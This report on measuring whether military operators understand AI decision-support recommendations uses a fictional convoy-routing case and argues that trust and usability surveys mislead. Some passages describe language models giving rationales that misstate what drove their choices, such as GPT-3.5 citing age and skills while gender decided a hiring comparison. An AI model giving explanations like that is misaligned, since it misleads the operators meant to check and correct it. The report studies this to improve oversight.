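# Measuring whether operators understand an AI system's recommendations

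## What an operator who understands a recommendation can do

Operator understanding is the degree to which a person who must accept or reject an AI system's recommendation knows what it is based on and when it is likely to be wrong. The topic belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Armed forces have a particular interest in it because they use software that proposes targets, routes and plans. They rely on an operator to judge each proposal before anyone acts on it, which is a safeguard only if the operator is able to judge it. Most evaluations ask operators whether they like or trust the system, but a person can do both without understanding it. To test understanding, an evaluator gives operators questions and tasks and scores their responses against the correct answers, called ground truth.

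Suppose a staff officer has to move forty trucks of fuel and ammunition from a railhead to a forward depot before dawn. Two roads lead there. The officer asks an assistant that runs on a large language model (software that produces text in reply to text) which one to take, and it recommends the northern road. In this report, a recommendation is any option, classification or plan that a system offers for a person to accept, change or reject. The assistant also gives a rationale, which is its reasons in words: the northern road is 25 kilometres shorter, its one bridge can bear the heaviest truck, and reports from the past ten days record no attacks on it, compared with two on the southern road. The officer has a few minutes to approve or reject the recommendation.

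Every statement in that rationale is true, but the recommendation is bad because the assistant counted attack reports without accounting for traffic. The northern road had no attacks because it had no traffic. Engineers closed it for repairs ten days ago and reopened it this evening. The southern road had two attacks on sixty convoys. Before the closure, the northern road was the more dangerous of the two, and the armed group responsible is still in the hills above it.

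### Recommendation systems in military use

The convoy is fictional, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems of this general type back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. An operator with enough patience could follow a tree branch by branch and learn why it recommended one road. Developers now train these systems on data instead, and a trained model contains no such list of rules to read.

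Wood and colleagues describe what these systems do using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a US Air Force colonel's description of how people make decisions. Early in the loop, the software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. Later, it generates and ranks courses of action. An operator may therefore depend on one product for both the picture and the plan based on it, with little independent information for checking either.

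According to Wood and colleagues, vendors also advertise language models as able to draft briefings and reports and to produce narrative explanations. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a data-integration platform, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and Palantir says users can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. But a language model generates its explanations the same way it generates any other text, and the reasons it gives may differ from whatever actually produced the recommendation. Outsiders can't easily establish how much military staffs rely on such explanations, because much of the design of these systems is secret.

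More information is public about targeting systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development, but militaries have used several in war. In the US-Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets, and got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and generate recommendations from it. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza.

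Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom that had needed more than two thousand. The remaining people matter so much because any checking the larger staff did in passing now falls to them or to the software. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval is enough depends partly on speed and partly on what the person approving can do.

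### Four abilities

"Understands" is too vague to score unless it is defined as specific tasks that a tester can watch an operator complete or fail. Four such tasks cover most of what people mean by the word.

**Stating what the recommendation rests on.** The convoy officer should be able to say that the assistant recommends the northern road because of its length, its bridge and the lack of attack reports. Anyone who can see the screen can read those reasons back, so the officer should also be able to explain that the third is based on a count of reports that doesn't account for how many trucks used the road. In targeting, the operator may need to know a confidence threshold. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early reporting on Lavender was wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed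 to accept. If so, an operator who approves a nomination without knowing that level does not know what the nomination means. Testers measure this ability with probes, which are factual questions they ask the operator during the task.

**Predicting what the system would recommend in another case.** A tester gives the officer a new pair of roads, alike in length and surface. Road A has had three attacks on 300 convoys (1 per cent), and road B has had two attacks on 20 (10 per cent). An officer who thinks the assistant calculates risk per convoy will predict A, but the assistant only counts attacks, so it will recommend B. Researchers call this exercise forward simulation. The operator sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the operator has already seen one output and predicts how it would change if the input changed, for example if the reports had recorded three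 attacks on the northern road. Both exercises are practical because the tester can check the prediction by running the assistant on the new input.

**Noticing when the system is wrong.** The officer has to notice an error without being told that anything is wrong. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors at present are often plausible but false outputs, with no obvious sign of failure. The northern road is an example, since it looks like a sensible choice and the statements supporting it are true. Testers measure this ability with planted errors, which are wrong recommendations or false reasons deliberately put into the test. The officer must also leave sound recommendations alone, because someone who objects to everything will catch every planted error without telling good recommendations from bad ones.

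Reliance is what the operator does with a recommendation, as opposed to how the operator feels about the system. It can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where people follow bad guidance, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Under-reliance is rejecting correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and substituted their own wrong judgment.

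People can have some of these abilities and lack the others. An officer may suspect that the northern road is a mistake but approve it anyway because the commander wants the trucks moving. Another officer, who has always used the southern road and distrusts computers, may reject the recommendation and be right by luck. A test with only this case would suggest that the second officer understands the recommendation, which another case would disprove. An officer may also predict exactly which road the assistant will choose but miss the error, having never asked whether counting attacks is a sensible way to choose a road.

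### Understanding the situation and understanding the system

To reject the northern road for a good reason, the officer needs to know something about the road and something about the assistant. People acquire these two kinds of knowledge in different ways.

Knowledge of the road is part of situation awareness, which human-factors researchers divide into three levels. At the lowest level, perception, the officer has seen the notice that engineers closed the northern road. At the second, comprehension, the officer understands that ten days without an attack are no evidence of safety, because the road had no traffic. At the highest, projection, the officer foresees that forty loaded trucks will pass under those hills in the dark, the first worthwhile target there in ten days. An officer can know about the closure without drawing the inference about safety, so a test of only whether the officer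 saw the notice will overestimate the officer's understanding.

An operator's knowledge of the assistant is a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and when it fails. It doesn't have to resemble an engineer's account. "It counts attacks and ignores traffic" is crude but excellent for this purpose. A detailed and correct explanation of how language models choose words would not have helped the officer tonight.

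Suppose a captain and a lieutenant receive the same recommendation. The captain drove the northern road last month, knows about the closure and that the armed group is still there, and would never have picked that route unaided. The captain understands the situation but misunderstands the system, believing that the assistant takes traffic into account when it compares attacks. When it recommends the northern road, the captain concludes that it must have newer information, and approves. The lieutenant has worked with the assistant for a year and knows its blind spots, including traffic, but came on shift an hour ago, missed the engineers' notice, and assumes that convoys have been using both roads as usual. The attack count therefore looks like fair evidence to the lieutenant, who also approves.

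A record of decisions would show the captain and the lieutenant making identical mistakes, but they need different remedies. The captain needs practice with the assistant's failures, and the lieutenant needs the closure notice on the screen. To recommend useful remedies, evaluators have to measure knowledge of the situation and knowledge of the system separately, with different questions and different answer keys. They can check answers about the situation against the state of the simulated world, and answers about the system against what it does when they run it.

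Operators can misjudge a situation even when no machine is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted these people and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos knew the sources about as well as a leader can, and they agreed, but the picture they gave was false. Ramos thinks AI that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Perhaps it would have, but it would also have given the platoon leader one more source to understand, and an operator who treats agreement among several inputs as proof will do the same when a machine has combined them.

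### Who requires understanding, and in what words

Several policy and legal texts already require operators to understand the systems they use. The widest in scope is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023, a set of non-binding commitments that nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under its measure G, states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration lists generating recommendations among the things AI does, so it covers the convoy assistant. It doesn't define "sufficiently", and although it calls for rigorous testing of the safety, security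 and effectiveness of AI capabilities, it calls only for training of personnel. It also mentions only the error of relying too much on the system. An operator trained solely to resist automation bias might make the opposite error, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

American policy is more detailed and much narrower. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed services to set training and doctrine so that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. The services must certify that operators have been trained. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment over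 the use of force. A test of operators' understanding would be an obvious way to show this. The directive has a whole section on testing hardware and software but does not require a test of understanding, so a service could comply by documenting a course and who attended it.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the convoy assistant. Targeting software is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and ranking the ones they have selected, but it is an awkward fit for a planning tool that serves many weapons without being part of any. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, would treat the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own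 right, and says this would need a new definition.

A revised directive may settle the point. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a quick revision would compress testing or curtail human judgment. He asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". In mid-August the Pentagon's list of directives, the U.S. Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who has to comply should check that list before relying on the older wording.

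Britain has built its policy around "appropriate human oversight" and NATO around "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Neither phrase refers to understanding, though it is hard to see how anyone could exercise oversight or judgment without it.

A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been negotiating a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote the provisional version of May 2025, which would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This comes closer to requiring measurement than anything in the declaration or the directive, because detecting automation bias requires comparing what operators accepted with what they should have accepted. But the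 word "or" would let a state mitigate the bias without measuring it, and the passage prescribes no method.

The European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison, although it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and decide to disregard or override the output. This list covers nearly the same abilities as the one above, but omits prediction. However, the duty concerns what the design makes possible. A provider could meet it with clear displays and a good manual, and the overseers might still approve the northern road. Article 14 specifies no test of whether overseers understand, and neither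 do the declaration, the American directive or the quoted UN passage. An organisation that wants to show its operators understand must therefore choose its own tasks and decide how many right answers are enough.

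## Why surveys of trust, satisfaction and usability mislead

Instead of setting operators such tasks, most organisations hand out a questionnaire at the end of an exercise and report the average rating. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), surveys account for most measurement of situation awareness in operational testing, the final trial of a US military system before units receive it. Studies of trust in machines also depend on questionnaires, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers most often write their own. Many of these consist of one question about how much the person trusts the system.

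### The usual questionnaires

The best-known trust questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure people's trust in automated systems of any kind. Operators rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) counts five statements of distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven of trust, such as "The system is dependable". To get a single score, the evaluator reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and adds up all twelve.

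*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a version of the scale adapted for a simulated combat identification aid. People also rated how much they could trust blue lights to mark soldiers and red lights to mark terrorists. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability, so they knew how much people should trust it, but the questionnaire recorded only how much people did trust it.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* also proposed an explanation satisfaction scale, which is meant to measure how far people *feel* they understand a system. People rate, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail and whether it leaves them understanding how the system works. The paper proposed separate methods for examining mental models. Evaluators who use only the satisfaction scale can't tell whether people understand the system or only feel that they do.

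The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s as a quick way to compare products, is older and broader. Users rate how much they agree with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the evaluator converts their answers into a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements is about whether the system's output is right, so the convoy assistant could score 95 even if it was wrong to recommend the northern road.

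Two other questionnaires deal with situation awareness. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor developed with aircrew, operators rate their understanding of the situation, the demands it made on their attention and the attention they had available. In the Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS), which came out of work with infantry, soldiers rate their own perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels of situation awareness.

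Anyone judging an evaluation should also check how it measured "understanding". Kohn and colleagues list several trust questionnaires with an understanding subscale, including one by Körber and the Trust in Automated Systems Test. Operators rate themselves on these subscales, so a claim that "understanding rose by a fifth" may mean only that they gave themselves higher marks.

### High trust from a misunderstanding

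If the captain and the lieutenant from the convoy example filled in the Jian scale, the captain, who believes that the assistant allows for traffic, would rate it as dependable. The lieutenant, who knows that it doesn't, would agree with the statement "I am wary of the system". The evaluator reverse-scores that statement, so agreeing with it lowers the lieutenant's trust score. The captain would therefore score higher than the lieutenant, even though the lieutenant understands the assistant better.

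Some survey items lower the scores of operators who understand the system. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses a trust questionnaire in which people rate whether they can count on the system "to be correct all the time". No current decision aid is correct all the time, so an operator who understood one would strongly disagree and get a lower trust score.

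A questionnaire can be a good measure of trust without measuring understanding, because trust doesn't require knowledge. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) quotes the definition behind Körber's questionnaire, under which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions "irrespective of the ability to monitor or to intervene". A person with no means of checking the system can fully meet this definition, but armed forces have operators review recommendations so that they can monitor the system and intervene.

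Trust is also a poor guide to what operators do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. It argues that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, since a person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. Twenty of the experiments also collected subjective ratings, so researchers with behavioural data evidently still find the ratings worth having. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to trained staff.

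### Operators cannot report what they missed

The lieutenant had missed the notice about the northern road but would probably still rate their awareness of the situation highly, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and they don't know the notice exists. Self-ratings are therefore likely to fail in the cases a tester most needs to find.

Endsley, who proposed the three levels of situation awareness, tested this in a 2020 meta-analysis of studies in which operators both rated their own awareness and answered probes. Some of the probes came from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which testers stop a simulation without warning and hide the displays before asking the questions. If people knew how aware they were, those who rated themselves higher would also have answered more probes correctly.

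Self-ratings of situation awareness mostly did not agree with probe scores, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering 38 measurement tools. Some studies found a moderate correlation between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Results for MARS and a related scale for crews were inconsistent. The one clear exception was a questionnaire for uneventful tasks, which agreed with SAGAT in a single train-driving simulation.

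Endsley's explanation is that people rate their confidence and how hard they had to work. One of the studies that Moens and colleagues report supports the part about confidence unusually well. Operators answered each probe and said how sure they were, which gave separate scores for accuracy and confidence. SART ratings rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. This is only one study, though, and studies usually find no clear relationship between SART ratings and accuracy.

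This evidence calls for caution. Endsley invented SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues found no review by anyone else that gave evidence on the validity of awareness self-ratings. Counting significant correlations is also crude, since a small study can easily miss a real but moderate relationship. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a 2019 synthesis by Endsley for using statistical significance to select and score results, which exaggerates effects. Their criticism concerned the link between awareness and performance.

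But according to Green and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by these critics (Bakdash, Marusich and others) also found that SART predicted mission performance only weakly and that MARS did not predict it at all. So the case against self-rated awareness does not depend on accepting Endsley's methods.

### SART mixes awareness with workload

SART has a further problem, which is visible in its arithmetic. The evaluator combines the three parts like this:

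SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator had available. Suppose the convoy officer rates each part from 1 to 7. On a quiet night the officer rates understanding at 5, demand at 2 and supply at 4, which gives a score of 7. On a busy night demand rises to 6 and the score drops to 3, even though the officer still rates understanding at 5 and supply at 4.

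Supply can raise the score. If the officer concentrates harder on the busy night and rates supply at 6, the score returns to 5, again with no change in understanding. This may be why some studies in Moens and colleagues' review found that SART scores rose with ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, although the formula subtracts demand.

*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. That is a good reason to measure workload, but not to include it in the SART score, because an evaluator who sees the score drop from 7 to 3 can't tell whether operators lost track of the situation or were merely busy. Reporting SART's three parts separately would remove that confusion, although the understanding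 part would still be a self-rating.

### Ratings follow the result

Suppose an officer follows an AI assistant's bad recommendation to send forty trucks along a northern road, and the armed group there happens to be asleep. The convoy arrives intact, and the pleased officer gives the recommendation a good rating. If the group had been awake, the officer would have rated the same recommendation poorly.

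*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid trial by trial. Seventy-five people studied a series of images and then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick out an image they had seen before from a distractor. In each trial they made an initial choice, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and rated their trust. Their ratings showed outcome bias. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in either case.

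Awareness ratings collected after an exercise have the same weakness, because they partly measure how well the exercise went. Moens and colleagues note that people who did well at a task may rate their awareness highly even when it was low, and people who did badly may underrate theirs.

Ratings can also change when the system's behaviour and the operators' performance stay about the same. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 active-duty American military personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats with an automated aid that marked likely targets and behaved the same way throughout. After each session with the aid, they filled in a version of the Jian scale. Participants found 79 per cent of the main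 targets in their first aided session, 80.5 per cent in the one that began at 1 a.m. and 78.3 per cent in the one that began at 7 a.m., but their trust in the aid fell over the same period.

The whole fall in trust can't be attributed to tiredness alone. By the later sessions, participants had also seen more of the aid's many false alarms, and may have had good reason to trust it less. They raised fewer false alarms themselves as the night went on. But an evaluator who surveyed them in the first session would have reported more trust than one who surveyed them at the end, even though the aid was the same and the detection rate was practically the same.

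### Explanations that feel like understanding

People overestimate how well they understand things even when no AI is involved. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. The ratings dropped because writing the explanations exposed gaps in their knowledge. They had mistaken familiarity with the devices for knowledge of the mechanisms. The illusion was much weaker for facts and procedures. People usually notice, for example, when they don't know the capital of a country.

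A satisfaction survey normally asks operators to rate how well they understand a recommendation without first asking them to explain it. A convoy officer may read an AI assistant's three reasons for taking the northern road and feel that the matter is clear. If asked to write down how the assistant compares the danger on two roads, the officer might notice that the comparison doesn't account for traffic.

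Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) drew explainable-AI researchers' attention to the problem in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI system that explained its advice. Their ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they had performed the task. In the same year, Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not reflect how much it helped them predict a model's output.

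Those experiments came before chat assistants, whose explanations are much longer and read much better. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people saw a language model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the explanations were worded to express the model's own uncertainty.

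In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without it, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those with greater AI literacy judged their results less accurately, which is a reason to doubt that a course in how AI works is enough to certify operators.

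Both experiments compared confidence with correctness and did not test whether people understood how the model had reached its answer. The participants were not military staff making military decisions, and newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies. Still, the finding about length concerns how people respond to text, and there is no obvious reason why better-written text would make them more careful. One would expect users of an assistant built on a language model to be highly satisfied with a rationale whether or not it is true.

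### The wording of the items

Questionnaires can also bias the answers people give. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the Jian scale, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, skews answers towards positive ratings. It is therefore risky to read an average above the midpoint as evidence that operators trust a system.

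Many people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. This acquiescence bias can raise a trust score when the scale has more trust items than distrust items. An operator who gives all twelve Jian statements a 6 without reading them gets 42 points from the seven trust items and 10 from the five distrust items, which become 2s after reversal. The total is 52, above the scale's midpoint of 48, so the operator appears to trust the system slightly more than not. With six items of each kind, the total would be 48.

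The 2026 concept-bottleneck study guarded against this by reversing the wording of three of the eight items in its trust questionnaire, for example from "very predictable" to "very unpredictable". Seven items had originally favoured the system, and the change left four favourable and four unfavourable.

The single total also combines trust and distrust. Wright and colleagues pooled Jian ratings from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets, and found that the items form two related but separate factors, trust and distrust. An operator can have a good deal of both. The operator who answered 6 to everything reports strong trust and strong distrust, but their total is close to that of someone who answered 4 to everything and has no strong feelings.

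Wright and colleagues also found that the item "I am familiar with the system" fitted badly with the rest. The two factors explained less than half of the variation in answers to it. This item is the only one of the twelve that comes close to measuring what an operator knows. Familiarity and trust are plausibly different things. If so, the total score is an even weaker measure of knowledge than the item list suggests.

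Careless answers add noise to survey results. Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of the 604 completed or partly completed questionnaires from the pooled studies. Some were incomplete or came from stand-ins for missing participants. In others, the respondent had given the same answer to all twelve items, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds. Few evaluations describe removing such responses, and tired operators at the end of an exercise have good reason to rush.

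Finally, the scale's development was weaker than its popularity suggests. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment from George Mason University, gives the original development work 46 per cent on a checklist of good practice. Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they reported no test of reliability or validity. They had people rate single words, and it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements.

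### What a survey score can support

Later research has filled part of that gap and provides the best argument for keeping the scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) gave 270 people a written description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Jian scores were higher for the good versions by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large difference. The scores were also the only significant predictor of whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, in a statistical model that explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in those intentions. A second study of the same size varied the system's integrity instead of its performance and also found large differences in trust.

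The scale does measure an attitude, and the attitude matters because an assistant that nobody is willing to use won't help anyone, however well they understand it. But McGrath and colleagues' participants had read in plain words how good the system was. The convoy officer has no such description and has the harder task of working out the assistant's quality from its recommendations. The participants also rated their intentions on the same questionnaire, so the result shows that their answers agree with each other. Kohn and colleagues note that self-reported trust and actual behaviour are correlated but don't consistently match.

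Surveys also have practical advantages. Green and colleagues point out that they need little preparation and don't interrupt the mission, whereas probes require testers to stop the mission and know the correct answers. McGrath and colleagues have cut the Jian scale to three items for repeated use. Comments can be more useful than scores. If nine of twenty operators write that they don't know what the confidence figure refers to, the tester can then ask all twenty what they think it means.

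Green and colleagues sensibly suggest choosing measures according to the system's purpose. If a system might affect awareness but exists for some other purpose, a well-tested survey may be enough to check that awareness has not suffered. If it exists to improve awareness, as most command-and-control systems do, they want objective measures and a comparison with the system it replaces. A tool that recommends courses of action to a commander belongs in the second group, because the operator's judgment is the safeguard.

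An evaluator who uses a survey can avoid some of the problems above without extra effort by collecting ratings before operators learn how the exercise turned out and by reporting trust and distrust separately. The table shows how much an evaluator can conclude from the resulting scores.

| Claim | Does a survey score support it? | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operators find the assistant easy to use | Yes | A usability survey |
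| Operators are willing to use it | Yes, as a statement of intention | A trust survey, and later a record of actual use |
| Operators trust the new version more than the old one | Yes, if both surveys had the same items and similar conditions | A trust survey for each version |
| Operators trust it as much as it deserves | No | The system's accuracy, and a record of what operators accepted and rejected |
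| Operators stayed aware of the situation | Weakly | Probes with known answers |
| Operators know what a recommendation rests on | No | Probes about the recommendation |
| The new explanations improved understanding | No | Operators' predictions of what the system will recommend, with and without the explanations |
| Operators will notice its mistakes | No | Planted errors mixed with sound recommendations |

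## Setting up the test: the answer key, the cases and the comparison groups

To use probes, predictions or planted errors, an evaluator needs the correct answers before testing the first operator. For the convoy assistant, the evaluator has to decide, in order, what the officer has to know, how to establish the right answers, which cases to present, which groups to compare, and how many people to recruit. The order matters because the answer key depends on which questions the evaluator chooses.

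### What the operator needs to know

Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes goal-directed task analysis, which breaks a job into the goals a person must reach, the decisions those goals involve and the information each decision requires. She wrote for designers, but testers can use the resulting list of information to decide what to ask operators.

Analysts build the list by interviewing people who do the job. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes step-by-step instructions by Debra Jones and Endsley. The analyst first reads manuals and job descriptions to learn the vocabulary, then interviews experts one at a time, for no more than two hours, preferably with a colleague who can check the notes while the conversation continues. From the notes, the analyst drafts a hierarchy of goals and attaches decisions and information to it. Experts then correct the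 draft one part at a time, because seeing all of it at once tends to overwhelm them. This often takes three to ten sessions. A larger group of experts then looks for gaps.

Jones and Endsley distinguish goals from tasks because tasks change with the equipment. "Ask the assistant for a route" is a task, while "Get the convoy to the depot before dawn" is a goal because it would stay the same if the army replaced the assistant. They also want decisions phrased as questions that need more than a yes or no, although one of their own Army examples, "Can I safely deploy my assets?", is a yes-or-no question.

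Much of the interviewer's skill is in asking follow-up questions, because experts often answer in raw data and the interviewer has to find out what they use it for. A logistics officer might first ask for the number of recent attacks on each road. When the interviewer asks why, the officer says it indicates how likely the convoy is to be attacked. The interviewer asks what else would help to judge that, and the officer mentions how many convoys have used each road. The interviewer adds traffic to the list, and the assistant leaves this factor out of its comparison.

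For the convoy, the finished analysis might contain these entries:

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the danger compare on the two roads? | Attack reports, number of convoys on each road, the closure notice | Ten days without traffic are no evidence of safety | Whether the armed group in the hills is likely to attack tonight |
| Which road can the convoy finish before dawn? | Distances, the bridge's limit, the weight of the heaviest truck | Travel time on each road | Where the trucks will be at first light if they leave an hour late |
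| How far does the assistant's comparison hold tonight? | Which reports the assistant used | It compares numbers of attacks, not attacks per convoy | In which other cases it would make the same mistake |

An ordinary goal-directed analysis would lack the last row, because Jones and Endsley list information without reference to technology. An evaluator who follows their method strictly can test the officer's understanding of the road but not of the assistant. Questions about the assistant have to come from its developers and from people who have used it long enough to see it fail.

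The analysis can take a lot of work. Defence Research and Development Canada (2014) collected information from 74 participants in three brigades and the army's staff college to find out what a commanding officer needs while away from the main command post. Green and colleagues note that researchers have already done the analysis for many fields, so it is worth looking for an existing one. No test has room for every entry, so the ones to keep are those that would change the officer's decision if the officer got them wrong.

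### Why the rationale cannot be the answer key

Questions about the situation are the easiest to score, because the scenario writer decides where the armed group is and when the engineers closed the road. It can be harder to tell whether a recommendation is right. The convoy case has an answer because the writer made the southern road safer, but experienced commanders may disagree about which of two plans of attack is better. When they might, an evaluator needs a panel of experts to judge each case independently, before they see the system's recommendation, and should drop any case on which the experts disagree.

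Such panels can be very small. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated a language-model assistant's answers on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave too little data to analyze meaningfully whether the pilots agreed. The researchers could not disclose classified documents, so they gave the assistant a published chapter on two-against-one tactics instead.

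The assistant's own rationale is an unreliable answer key for natural questions to ask operators, such as "Why did the system recommend the northern road?" An officer could get full marks by reading three reasons off the screen, which tests only reading. Those reasons may also misstate what produced the recommendation.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early chat model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. If its explanations had been accurate, it would still have preferred the younger candidate. An operator who repeated the stated reasons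 would have been wrong about what drove the choice.

The problem extends beyond GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models in general have no access to the processes that produce their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested two small models and found almost no correlation between what changed the models' decisions and what their explanations mentioned. Special training raised the correlation to as much as 0.69, so better rationales are possible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is even more favourable, arguing that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. But an answer key has to be right in every case, and a rationale that helps on average can still be wrong about a particular one.

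### Rerunning the system to build the key

A safer way to build the answer key is to change the input and observe the system's response. The evaluator lists the inputs that might matter, including some that the rationale doesn't mention, then replaces or removes each one in turn while keeping the rest unchanged. For each change, the evaluator runs the assistant several times and counts how often the recommendation changes. Each run needs a fresh session, which *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls essential because an earlier answer left in the conversation can bias the next one.

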